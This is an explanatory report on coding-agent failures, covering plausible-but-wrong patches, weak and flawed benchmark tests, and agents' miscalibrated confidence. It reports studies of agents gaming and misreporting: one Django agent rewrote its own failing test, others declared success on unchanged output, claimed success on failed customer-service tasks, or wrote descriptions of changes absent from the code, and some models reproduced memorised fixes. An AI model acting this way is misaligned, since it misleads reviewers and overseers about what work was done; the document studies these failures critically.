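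In another Django issue, the agent ignored the framework's standard method for SQL specific to the SQLite database, wrote the logic from scratch and got it wrong. Even a working rewrite leaves the project with two copies of the logic to maintain, and developers may fix the next bug in only one of them.

Searching for a function is hard without knowing its name. If the shop's encoding helper is named `build_link`, a search for "encode" may well miss it. A maintainer knows the name and can supply it in review.

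*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, October 2026) measured how often reviewers' comments name a file, function or class that already exists in the repository outside the files the merge request changed. A program found and checked these names in comments on merge requests opened since December 2024 in public repositories with at least 100 stars. Of 92,042 comments on agents' merge requests, 6.5% named such an item. When the same names were looked up in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1% to 1.4% of comments had a match. One reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function was in a file the agent had not touched.

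The true share is probably higher, at roughly 9%. This estimate corrects for the references the program missed and for its false alarms, but the correction rests on a small sample. On agents' merge requests, the program found an estimated 59% of these references, and about 18% of the comments it flagged were false alarms. Some reviewers mention an item only in passing. In a sample judged by language models, 68% of the confirmed references on agents' merge requests directed the contributor to the item, for instance to reuse or follow it, compared with 79% on people's merge requests.

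Reviewers point people to existing code too, and these comments give little reason to think that agents miss more of it than people do. In the 1,845 repositories where Farrag could compare the two groups, each tenfold increase in code files multiplied the odds of a reference to outside code by 1.40 for agents and 1.41 for people. The planned statistical comparison found a slightly steeper rise for agents, but that difference disappeared under other reasonable assumptions, and Farrag concludes that the evidence does not establish a robust difference. The groups also overlap, since more than half of the comments on agents' work concern merge requests that developers opened under their own accounts, and some of the "human" merge requests may contain undeclared AI code.

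### Keeping the first hypothesis after contrary evidence

If a test still fails after an edit, that is evidence that the agent's explanation or patch is wrong. Liu and colleagues saw agents respond by resubmitting nearly the same patch with a variable renamed, or by declaring success although the output had not changed. In one Django run, the patch failed a test the agent had written itself, so the agent rewrote the test, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage".

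These runs drag on. OpenHands reached 80% of its successes within 25 rounds, but needed 54 rounds to cover 80% of its failures.

Bouzenia labelled how each step in 120 trajectories related to the one before. The table gives the percentage of labelled steps with each relationship, first in successful runs and then in failed ones.

| Behaviour | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
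| Repeated the previous action | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 |
| Chose an action that ignored the last result | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| Took an action that did not match its stated thought | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 4.8 |
| Misread the last result | 4.0 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

For all three agents, repetition and ignored results are more common in failed runs than in successful ones, while misreading is about equally common in both. Each agent had only about ten successful runs, so small differences mean little. An agent can read a failure correctly and carry on as before. RepairAgent, which ran on the old model GPT-3.5, often wrote that the previous fix had failed and that it needed a new one, without explaining why.

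Agents rarely misread feedback at any given step, but a single misreading can determine the outcome of a run. RepairAgent once had a correct patch by its sixth step, tried to refine it and submitted an empty edit by mistake. It then concluded that its earlier fixes had not worked and continued to step 38. In another run, the system reported that the last fix was empty, and RepairAgent began searching the code for empty function arguments.

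Telling an agent to change course more readily wouldn't be enough, because Liu and colleagues also found agents that dropped an approach after one failure and left fragments of several incompatible fixes behind. They added a second agent, also running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to review the first one's plans and progress. The pair resolved 24 of 108 issues on which OpenHands had failed, including five where it had made an evasive repair and six where it had misread output. OpenHands alone with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet resolved seven. The reviewer had an advantage because its prompt listed the kinds of failure that the researchers had found partly in these same issues, and a second attempt also solves some issues by luck.

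### Why project knowledge is missing

The annotators attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment. The first two categories are hard to separate. In one task, the agent had to pass encryption settings to psql, the command-line client of the PostgreSQL database. It passed them as arguments, but psql takes them from environment variables. The annotators classed this as missing knowledge, but the reviewing agent supplied the correction using the same model, so the information was available in the model and the first agent had failed to use it.

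A model can have project-specific knowledge only if somebody wrote it down where training or a search could reach it. The scikit-learn developers, for example, decided what to do about their `copy` argument in a merge request discussion. Maintainers may remember similar debates from years ago. The code shows which design they chose, but seldom what they rejected or why.

Conventions are even harder to look up, because often nobody decided on them. Farrag cites 2014 work by Allamanis and colleagues, who found that many coding conventions are unwritten, emerge within a codebase, and can be inferred only by looking at the whole codebase. An agent that reads a hundred lines at a time may see two examples of a pattern and miss the forty that contradict it.

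The 25% figure probably understates this problem in real projects. A patch that breaks an unwritten convention usually passes a benchmark's tests, so it never enters a study of failed attempts.

### Controlled tests of instruction files

Projects can record some of this knowledge in instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which reach the model in different ways. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the agent Mistral Vibe puts the top-level file in the prompt at the start and adds a subfolder's file only when it reads something in that folder. If it reads only files in the wrong folder, it never receives the right folder's instructions.

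*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The researchers built 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. They ran four combinations of agent and model with the developers' file, with an agent-generated file, and with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 SWE-bench issues. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

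The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2 points on the new tasks and 0.5 on SWE-bench, but these drops could also be chance. Generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. But they took just as many steps to reach a file that the reference patch had changed, even though most of the instruction files contained an overview of the codebase. On this evidence, an overview does not stop agents from searching in the wrong place. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting instruction files to requirements that the README doesn't already cover.

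Their design may hide some of the benefit of instruction files. A language model had rewritten each task as a detailed specification, which left less for an instruction file to add. Success depended only on passing tests, so an agent got no credit for using the shared helper or following the project's style.

Khatri ran a smaller experiment with newer models, on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the project's file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm. Khatri also read the attempts that narrowly failed and found engineering mistakes, such as the Firebase retries, that no fact in the file would have prevented.

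One instruction did seem to save time. The file for the compiler project opshin included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner. This comparison covers only five tasks, and the patches were not correct any more often.

None of this shows whether maintainers prefer the resulting merge requests. Farrag cites a study by Arabat and Sayagh in which adding an instruction file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

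## Why a change can pass the tests and still be wrong

Most of the success rates quoted so far measure how many patches pass a benchmark's tests. The web shop's agent would also have counted as successful if the project's test had registered only one account.

Each test runs the software in only one situation. Let $X$ be all the situations in which the changed code can run, $f(x)$ the behaviour the project wants in situation $x$, and $p(x)$ the behaviour after the patch. A correct patch has $p(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$. The tests cover only a small sample $S$ of these situations, so a plausible patch meets a weaker condition:

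$$p(x) = f(x) \text{ for every } x \in S$$

A patch that fails only on cases outside the tested sample $S$ still passes the tests. Developers choose the sample with some care, but usually with their own patch in mind. They test the cases they found tricky, and an agent that solves the issue differently may get other cases wrong.

The problem is older than language models. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term "plausible patch", meaning a patch that passes the tests but may be wrong, to work by Qi and colleagues on earlier repair programs. In 2015, Martinez and colleagues checked 84 plausible patches for Java bugs by hand and found only 11 correct. Unlike those programs, an agent on SWE-bench can't see the tests while it works, so when its wrong patch passes, it's usually because the tests happened not to cover the mistake.

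### One missing test in SymPy

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) works through sympy-22714, an issue from the mathematics library SymPy. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it builds them, but users can switch this evaluation off. One user did so, tried to create a point with coordinates 1 and 2, and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted."

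Neither coordinate is imaginary. SymPy checks each coordinate by taking its imaginary part with `im()`, and raises the error if Python treats the result as true. Normally `im(1)` gives 0, which counts as false. With evaluation off, `im()` returns something that Python treats as true whatever the coordinate is.

The CodeStory agent put the check inside `if evaluate:`, so SymPy skips it when evaluation is off. The developers instead fixed the check itself, so that it raises the error only if `im(a).is_zero is False`, meaning SymPy can establish that the imaginary part is not zero.

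| Coordinates | Evaluation | Old code | Agent's patch | Reference patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | On | Point | Point | Point |
| Imaginary | On | Error | Error | Error |
| Real | Off | Error (the bug) | Point | Point |
| Imaginary | Off | Error | Point (wrong) | Error |

The patches differ only in the last row, which the benchmark's tests did not cover. One new test can tell them apart by creating `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit, and checking for the error. The old code handled this case correctly, and the agent's patch broke it. Like the Django agent that ignored every exception, this agent got rid of an error by disabling the code that raised it.

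### How PatchDiff finds such a test

Wang and colleagues did not write that test by hand. Their program PatchDiff compares an agent's patch with the reference patch in six steps:

1. It skips the pair if the patches are identical apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chains of function calls that lead from a test to a function changed by either patch. The first function in each chain that lies outside the test files becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably have definite expectations of it.
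3. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the shortest chains.
4. For each target, it gives the model GPT-4o-mini both patches, the relevant code and example call chains. The model has to work out how the patches affect the target and write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It makes ten attempts.
5. If an attempt doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail on both, the model gets two rounds to repair them.
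6. It discards tests that exercise functions other than the target and runs the rest 20 times on each version. A test survives only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last step removes most tests that fail at random. PatchDiff needs a reference patch, so it can check old benchmark results but can't help a maintainer with an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

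### What it found in three agents' patches

Wang and colleagues examined 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified by CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, whose resolve rates ranged from 53.0% to 62.2%.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original merge request changed. Of the patches that passed those tests, 68 (7.8%) failed another test in the project's full suite that the reference patch passed. In one Django task, CodeStory had to write session data in an older format, but Django's existing function for reading that format could not decode the result. The 7.8% excludes patches that broke only tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces. A project that runs all its tests in CI should catch patches like these before anyone reviews them.

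PatchDiff found that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference patch. The full tests had missed 215 of these. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, so one researcher inspected a sample of 77 and discussed the doubtful cases with another. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches damaged existing behaviour, as in the SymPy example. Six fixed only part of the problem. Three included unnecessary changes, such as a repeated line in Django that put duplicate items in a list. The last two contained plain coding errors. One tried to catch a type of exception that wasn't defined in the file, which causes an error only when Python reaches that line.

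### Why 51 patches could not be judged

One undecided patch concerned the plotting library Matplotlib, where saving a figure in Python's "pickle" format crashed because the figure's canvas could not be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves out the canvas when saving and sets it to `None` when loading, a common way to handle such objects. With the reference patch, the canvas is available again after loading. The issue reported only the crash, not whether a loaded figure needs its canvas.

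Both patches belong to $H$, the programs that fit the text. PatchDiff can show that they behave differently, but not whether the agent's patch belongs to $H^*$, the programs that the project's developers would accept. The reference patch doesn't settle this either, because it is only one acceptable answer and doesn't show which alternatives the developers would have refused.

These issues had passed OpenAI's filter for clarity, and the researchers had more information than the agent, including the reference patch. They still could not work out the intent in two thirds of the sampled cases. A maintainer could probably work out the intent of many of them from memory, though maintainers also reject plausible patches for reasons that no test covers. More testing would not have resolved the agent's question about the canvas, but the agent could have asked, or mentioned its choice in the merge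 request so that a reviewer could object.

The reference patch can also be worse than the agent's. In another SymPy task, the code had to print one-element tuples with a trailing comma, as Python requires. The agent's patch left empty tuples alone, but the reference patch added the comma to every tuple, so an empty one prints as `(,)`, which is not valid Python. An evaluation that counts every difference from the reference as an error would penalize the agent's patch here.

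### Patches that do more than the issue asked

Wang and colleagues broke each of the 77 patches into separate changes in behaviour, matched these with the changes in the reference patch, and looked for the one that caused the difference PatchDiff had found.

| Cause of the difference | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches changed the same behaviour, in different ways | 36 (46.8%) | The comma in SymPy tuples |
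| The agent added a change | 21 (27.3%) | Special handling of the input 0 in a SymPy vector function |
| No changes matched | 16 (20.8%) | In Django, the agent changed a class and the developers changed the condition for an error |
| The agent left out a change | 4 (5.2%) | In Matplotlib, the agent stopped a warning in one function but not in another |

The agents' patches added behaviour about five times as often as they left it out. Of the 21 additions, 13 handled extra situations, for instance with another safety check. In the other eight, the agent changed logic that the developers had left alone. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 patches judged incorrect.

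Some extra checks may make the software more robust, but each one also sets how the software behaves in a case the issue didn't cover. The project's developers may have wanted the opposite behavior, and someone has to review and maintain every check.

All these patches had passed the benchmark's tests, so the ratio does not show that agents in general add more than they omit. A patch that omits a required change tends to fail those tests and be excluded from the sample, while a needless addition seldom makes a patch fail. Omissions are therefore probably much more common among all the agents' patches than the 5.2% in this sample.

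### Where 6.2 and 6.4 points come from

Wang and colleagues report that incorrect patches inflated the three agents' resolve rates by 6.2 percentage points (in the abstract) or 6.4 (in the body of the paper).

The calculation behind 6.4 is easy to follow. If 22 in 77 of all 260 differing patches are incorrect, that makes about 74. Another 23 patches failed the full tests although PatchDiff had found no difference, for a total of about 97 of the 877 plausible patches. The paper puts this share at 11.0%, and the average resolve rate was 58.5%, so

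$$0.110 \times 58.5 \approx 6.4$$

The paper gives no calculation for the 6.2, and the figure cannot be derived from the paper's numbers. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* still quotes it, so both figures are in circulation.

The gap between them is small compared with the other uncertainties. With a sample of 77, the share of incorrect patches has a margin of error of about nine points, so the inflation could be anywhere from about 5 to 8 points. The undecided patches add more uncertainty because the estimate counts none of them as incorrect. If all 51 were incorrect, the inflation would be about 18 points.

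### Stronger tests for newer agents

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 11,041 plausible patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They first had GPT-5 write extra tests for lines around the change that no test had reached. They then had it write deliberately faulty versions of the reference patch that still passed the tests, and add tests to catch them.

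The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Resolve rates also fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample from the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, so difficult tasks do not necessarily have thorough tests.

Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, which is probably too strong. In their main example, a Django issue asked for a new way to pass a database password to a client program. The reference patch converts the password to text before passing it on. The project's tests only used text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed them, but failed a new test that used a non-text password. It is debatable whether Django should accept a number as a password, and Wang and colleagues were undecided about similar questions.

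The new tests also came from a model that had seen the reference patch. Yu and colleagues found by hand that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of that patch, and corrected them. Leaving out those tasks lowers the rejected share to 15.2%. Even so, weak tests were still a problem for the agents of late 2025.

Of 100 rejected patches inspected, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes. Incomplete fixes were far more common than in the earlier sample, but the two studies sorted patches differently, and the tests in this one were designed to check for missing cases.

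### When the agent writes the tests

An agent that writes its own tests has no access to $f$, the intended behaviour. It takes the expected results from $g$, its interpretation of the issue, so each test checks whether the patch's output, $p(x)$, equals $g(x)$. If $g$ is wrong and the patch follows it, the test still passes, as it did for the shop's agent.

The code can also influence the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short programming tasks, choosing faults that were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote later in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description.

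The gap remained when models were told to reason step by step or to verify the tests. Adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average when a model could already see the code, which suggests that the models took their expected results mainly from the code. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) provides similar evidence. Models given buggy code wrote more tests that confirmed the bug (3.84% of all tests) than tests that exposed it (2.98%).

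Writing the tests first, in a separate conversation, is therefore an easy improvement, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults. They can also require behaviour that isn't in the specification. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) classified 100 invalid tests written by models and found that 28% had this problem.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to generate patches and tests separately for 449 tasks based on real issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o, 33.0% of the patches that passed the generated tests failed the benchmark's.

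They then let Claude revise the failing patches and tests until the patches passed the tests. Another 22 patches passed their generated tests this way, but 14 of them still failed the benchmark's tests, and the net gain was five resolved issues. In one task, Django's admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation. The generated test checked only a single simple value. The revised patch displayed that value correctly but showed a blank for data that could not be converted to JSON. The developers wanted Django to show such data anyway.

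*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents do better when they write tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and resolved 71.8%.

They then changed the prompts for four models and ran the same 500 tasks again:

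| Model | Instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved tasks is statistically significant, but a real loss is still possible, since Kimi's drop could be as large as 6.4 points. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code. The benchmark's tests determined which tasks counted as resolved, so the experiment could not show whether an agent's tests had protected behaviour that the benchmark doesn't check.

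The contents of the test files help explain why the files made so little difference. In its tasks with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that print a value and only five assertions, which check a value automatically. The agent has to judge printed values itself, using the same reading of the issue that it used to write the patch.

Some evidence supports generated tests. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that works out the requirements in an issue and then generates tests from them. Between 23% and 46% of its tests were correct, compared with 13% for a simple prompt, and the paper reports that even imperfect tests improved the patches considerably. This fits the other results if the tests mostly catch coding mistakes. A test can show that a patch doesn't do what the agent intended, but if the agent misunderstood the issue, the expected results need to come from something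 other than its own interpretation.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also fail a patch that does everything the issue asked. In OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention.

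One of these tasks was to make Pylint's diagram tool use Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers created in their own patch. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any diagram test runs.

OpenAI selected hard tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Such tests also favour models that have memorised the original fix. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce a reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a task's identifier.

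OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and in a separate review, with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%).

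Some tests were too strict, some enforced requirements missing from the description, and some descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the investigator agents named it in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If the engineers were right, a model that solved every sound task and every task with weak tests would have reached only about 75%, so the leading model must have passed at least 36 tasks with other serious flaws. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, reproduced fixes from its training data, or copied them from the projects' commit histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark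 because some models copied solutions this way.

OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so an independent check is useful. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the audit doesn't appear to count tasks whose tests are too weak.

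The two kinds of error can hide each other. Let $c$ be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, $r$ the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and $a$ the share of incorrect patches that they accept. The resolve rate is then

$$R = c(1 - r) + (1 - c)a$$

Suppose 60% of an agent's patches are correct ($c$), and the tests reject 10% of correct patches ($r$) and accept 15% of incorrect ones ($a$). Out of every 100 patches, the tests then accept 54 correct and 6 incorrect ones. The resolve rate is 60%, the same as the share of correct patches, but if a team merged every patch that passed, one in ten of the merged patches would be wrong.

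### Benchmarks written from scratch

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models, because merge requests and their tests were not written as self-contained exam questions. DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve published in July 2026, appears to take this approach. Its title, as cited in *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark for work on the software that runs AI models, includes the phrase "original, long-horizon engineering tasks".

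A newly written benchmark task has no public fix for a model to remember, at least at first, and its writers can compare the tests with the description before any agent sees either. The tests still cover only some of the behaviour. The writers are also likely to describe everything the tests check, which is fairer to the agent but leaves out much of the difficulty of working from an issue like Ana's.

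## Why agents report success on failed work

The web shop's agent ended its description with "All tests pass." The tests did pass, but the patch was wrong, and the statement would have reassured most reviewers.

The common complaint that coding agents are confidently wrong covers several faults. An agent may write in a confident tone, stating without a hedge that login now works. When asked how likely its patch is to be correct, it may give a probability far above its actual success rate. Or its description may not match the patch, listing a change that isn't in the code or a check that never ran. These faults can occur separately. The shop's agent had the confident tone, but its description matched its patch, and nobody asked it for a probability.

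### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent submits ten patches, three of which are correct, and gives each a 30% chance of being correct. The agent is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability equals the actual success rate, but the identical scores don't help anyone choose which patches to merge.

Now suppose the agent gives the three correct patches 95% and the seven wrong ones 90%. Its discrimination is perfect, because every correct patch scores higher than every wrong one, but its calibration is terrible. A team that kept records could learn to accept patches scored 95% and reject those scored 90%. That wouldn't work with the ten identical scores, which don't separate correct patches from wrong ones.

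A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

Here $s_+$ is the score of a success and $s_-$ the score of a failure. The identical scores have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the 95/90 scores have an AUROC of 1.

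Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions with similar scores, find the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The ECE is 0 for the identical scores and 0.645 for the 95/90 scores.

### Predictions before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files and the version history but could not run the tests.

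The researchers asked for estimates at several points. Before the work, the estimating agent had only the task and the repository. During the work, it also had the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch in place. In a variant of this review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving a number.

The table shows the average predicted chance of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

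| Model | Patches that passed | Before the work | Reviewing the patch | Reviewing it for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average predicted success rate is well above the actual rate, and the errors are mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of predictions for successful attempts put it below 30%.

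Flaws in the benchmark could explain part of the gap. In OpenAI's later review, engineers judged about 25% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks broken for reasons other than weak tests. If the sample had the same share of such tasks, and the tests had wrongly rejected a correct patch on every one of them, the true success rates would be about 60%, 47% and 52%, still below what the models predicted when they reviewed the patches.

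AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, although one would expect seeing the patch to improve a reviewer's judgment. The intervals are wide, with Claude's 95% interval running from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If seeing the patch made no difference, AUROC would still fall for all three models about one time in eight. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that seeing a patch hurts, and no good evidence that it helps.

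Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts an agent from the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent had to add support for a new dark-mode setting in the browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine. After it read a tidy implementation, its estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

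Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. The estimates fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a drop is not good evidence that an agent has realised it is in trouble. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failures. A team that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed.

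### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding prompt made the worst errors much less common. The share of failed patches that got a score of 70% or more fell from 72% with the ordinary review to 45% with the bug-finding prompt. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

In one case from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, a search result had to include an identifier. The patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary review rated the patch 85%. The agent looking for bugs found that a later function, which builds the output, would still drop the field. It rated the patch 25%, and the patch failed.

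But lower scores can improve calibration without adding any information. When most patches are wrong, subtracting ten points from every estimate brings the average closer to the actual success rate and leaves the ranking unchanged. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the scores fell for correct and failed patches. GPT's scores fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on failed ones, so the bug-finding prompt did little more than lower every score. A standard statistical correction of GPT's ordinary scores reduced its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected scores are still close to useless for picking out correct patches.

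For the other two models, the prompt may have added information. Gemini's scores fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on correct ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The difference between failed and correct patches is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09), which is unsurprising given that Gemini had only 22 successes.

### Accepting patches at 70% confidence

Suppose a team merges every patch that the reviewing agent rates at 70% or more, with no human review. Let $c$ be the share of patches that are correct, $t$ the share of correct patches that reach the threshold, and $f$ the share of wrong patches that reach it. The share of merged patches that are wrong is

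$$W = \frac{(1-c)f}{(1-c)f + ct}$$

The three models' average success rate was 28%, so 100 patches contain 28 correct ones and 72 wrong ones. With the ordinary review, $f = 0.72$, and about 52 wrong patches reach the threshold. If all 28 correct patches reach it too, which is a generous assumption, the team merges 80 patches, of which 52 (65%) are wrong. With the bug-finding prompt, $f = 0.45$, and about 32 of 60 merged patches are wrong.

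Without any filter, 72% of the merged patches would be wrong, so the ordinary review achieves little. The result for the bug-finding prompt is probably too favourable, because the prompt also lowered the scores of correct patches, and some of the 28 correct patches would miss the threshold. To reduce the share of wrong patches to 10% while keeping every correct one, the filter could let through only about 4% of the wrong patches. The same arithmetic applies to deployed systems that filter patches by confidence or validation before a person reviews them.

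Better models lower the share of merged patches that are wrong, even if they are no better at assessing their own work. If 80 of 100 patches were correct and $f$ were still 0.72, about 14 of 94 merged patches would be wrong.

Agreement between models doesn't make a prediction reliable either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether a patch would pass on 87% of the tasks, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases.

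### Confident wording in failed runs

Agents usually end with a message that doesn't say how likely it is that the task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted how often that message claims success when the task has failed. The main data are 9,876 runs of customer-service tasks by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program grades each run by checking the final state of the database, so the agent's account doesn't affect the grade.

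Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks, 47% of the failed retail tasks and 3% of the failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the device or account. This may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks differ in other ways too. In a second data set, coding agents operated personal apps. Of the failed runs in which they recorded a final status, they marked 75.8% as successful. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

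Confident wording also misled the language models that Advani used to read each run and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Runs with phrases such as "has been successfully updated" scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not anything had been updated. No combination of the five judges and five prompts had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. A second model that reads an agent's closing message is therefore a weak safeguard.

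### Descriptions that do not match the code

A merge request's description is easier to check because the code is beside it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 closed merge requests by five agents. It used a program to score each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. The program flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as clear mismatches.

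The mismatch rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Copilot starts from a draft, so some of its mismatches may be abandoned drafts that describe work the agent never did. Consistent with this, Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the patch isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched merge request descriptions classified by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that the patch did not contain, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete. These percentages are shares of the mismatched descriptions, not of all agents' merge requests.

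Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others, not counting requests that were still open. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the task type and the size of the change. It doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections, because maintainers are unlikely to merge a request with no finished code, whatever its description.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result for agents, whose descriptions were slightly more similar to their patches than people's were (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure of text similarity). But these measures mostly show whether two texts are about the same thing, so a description claiming that every form now validates its input would score highly against a patch that validates only one form.

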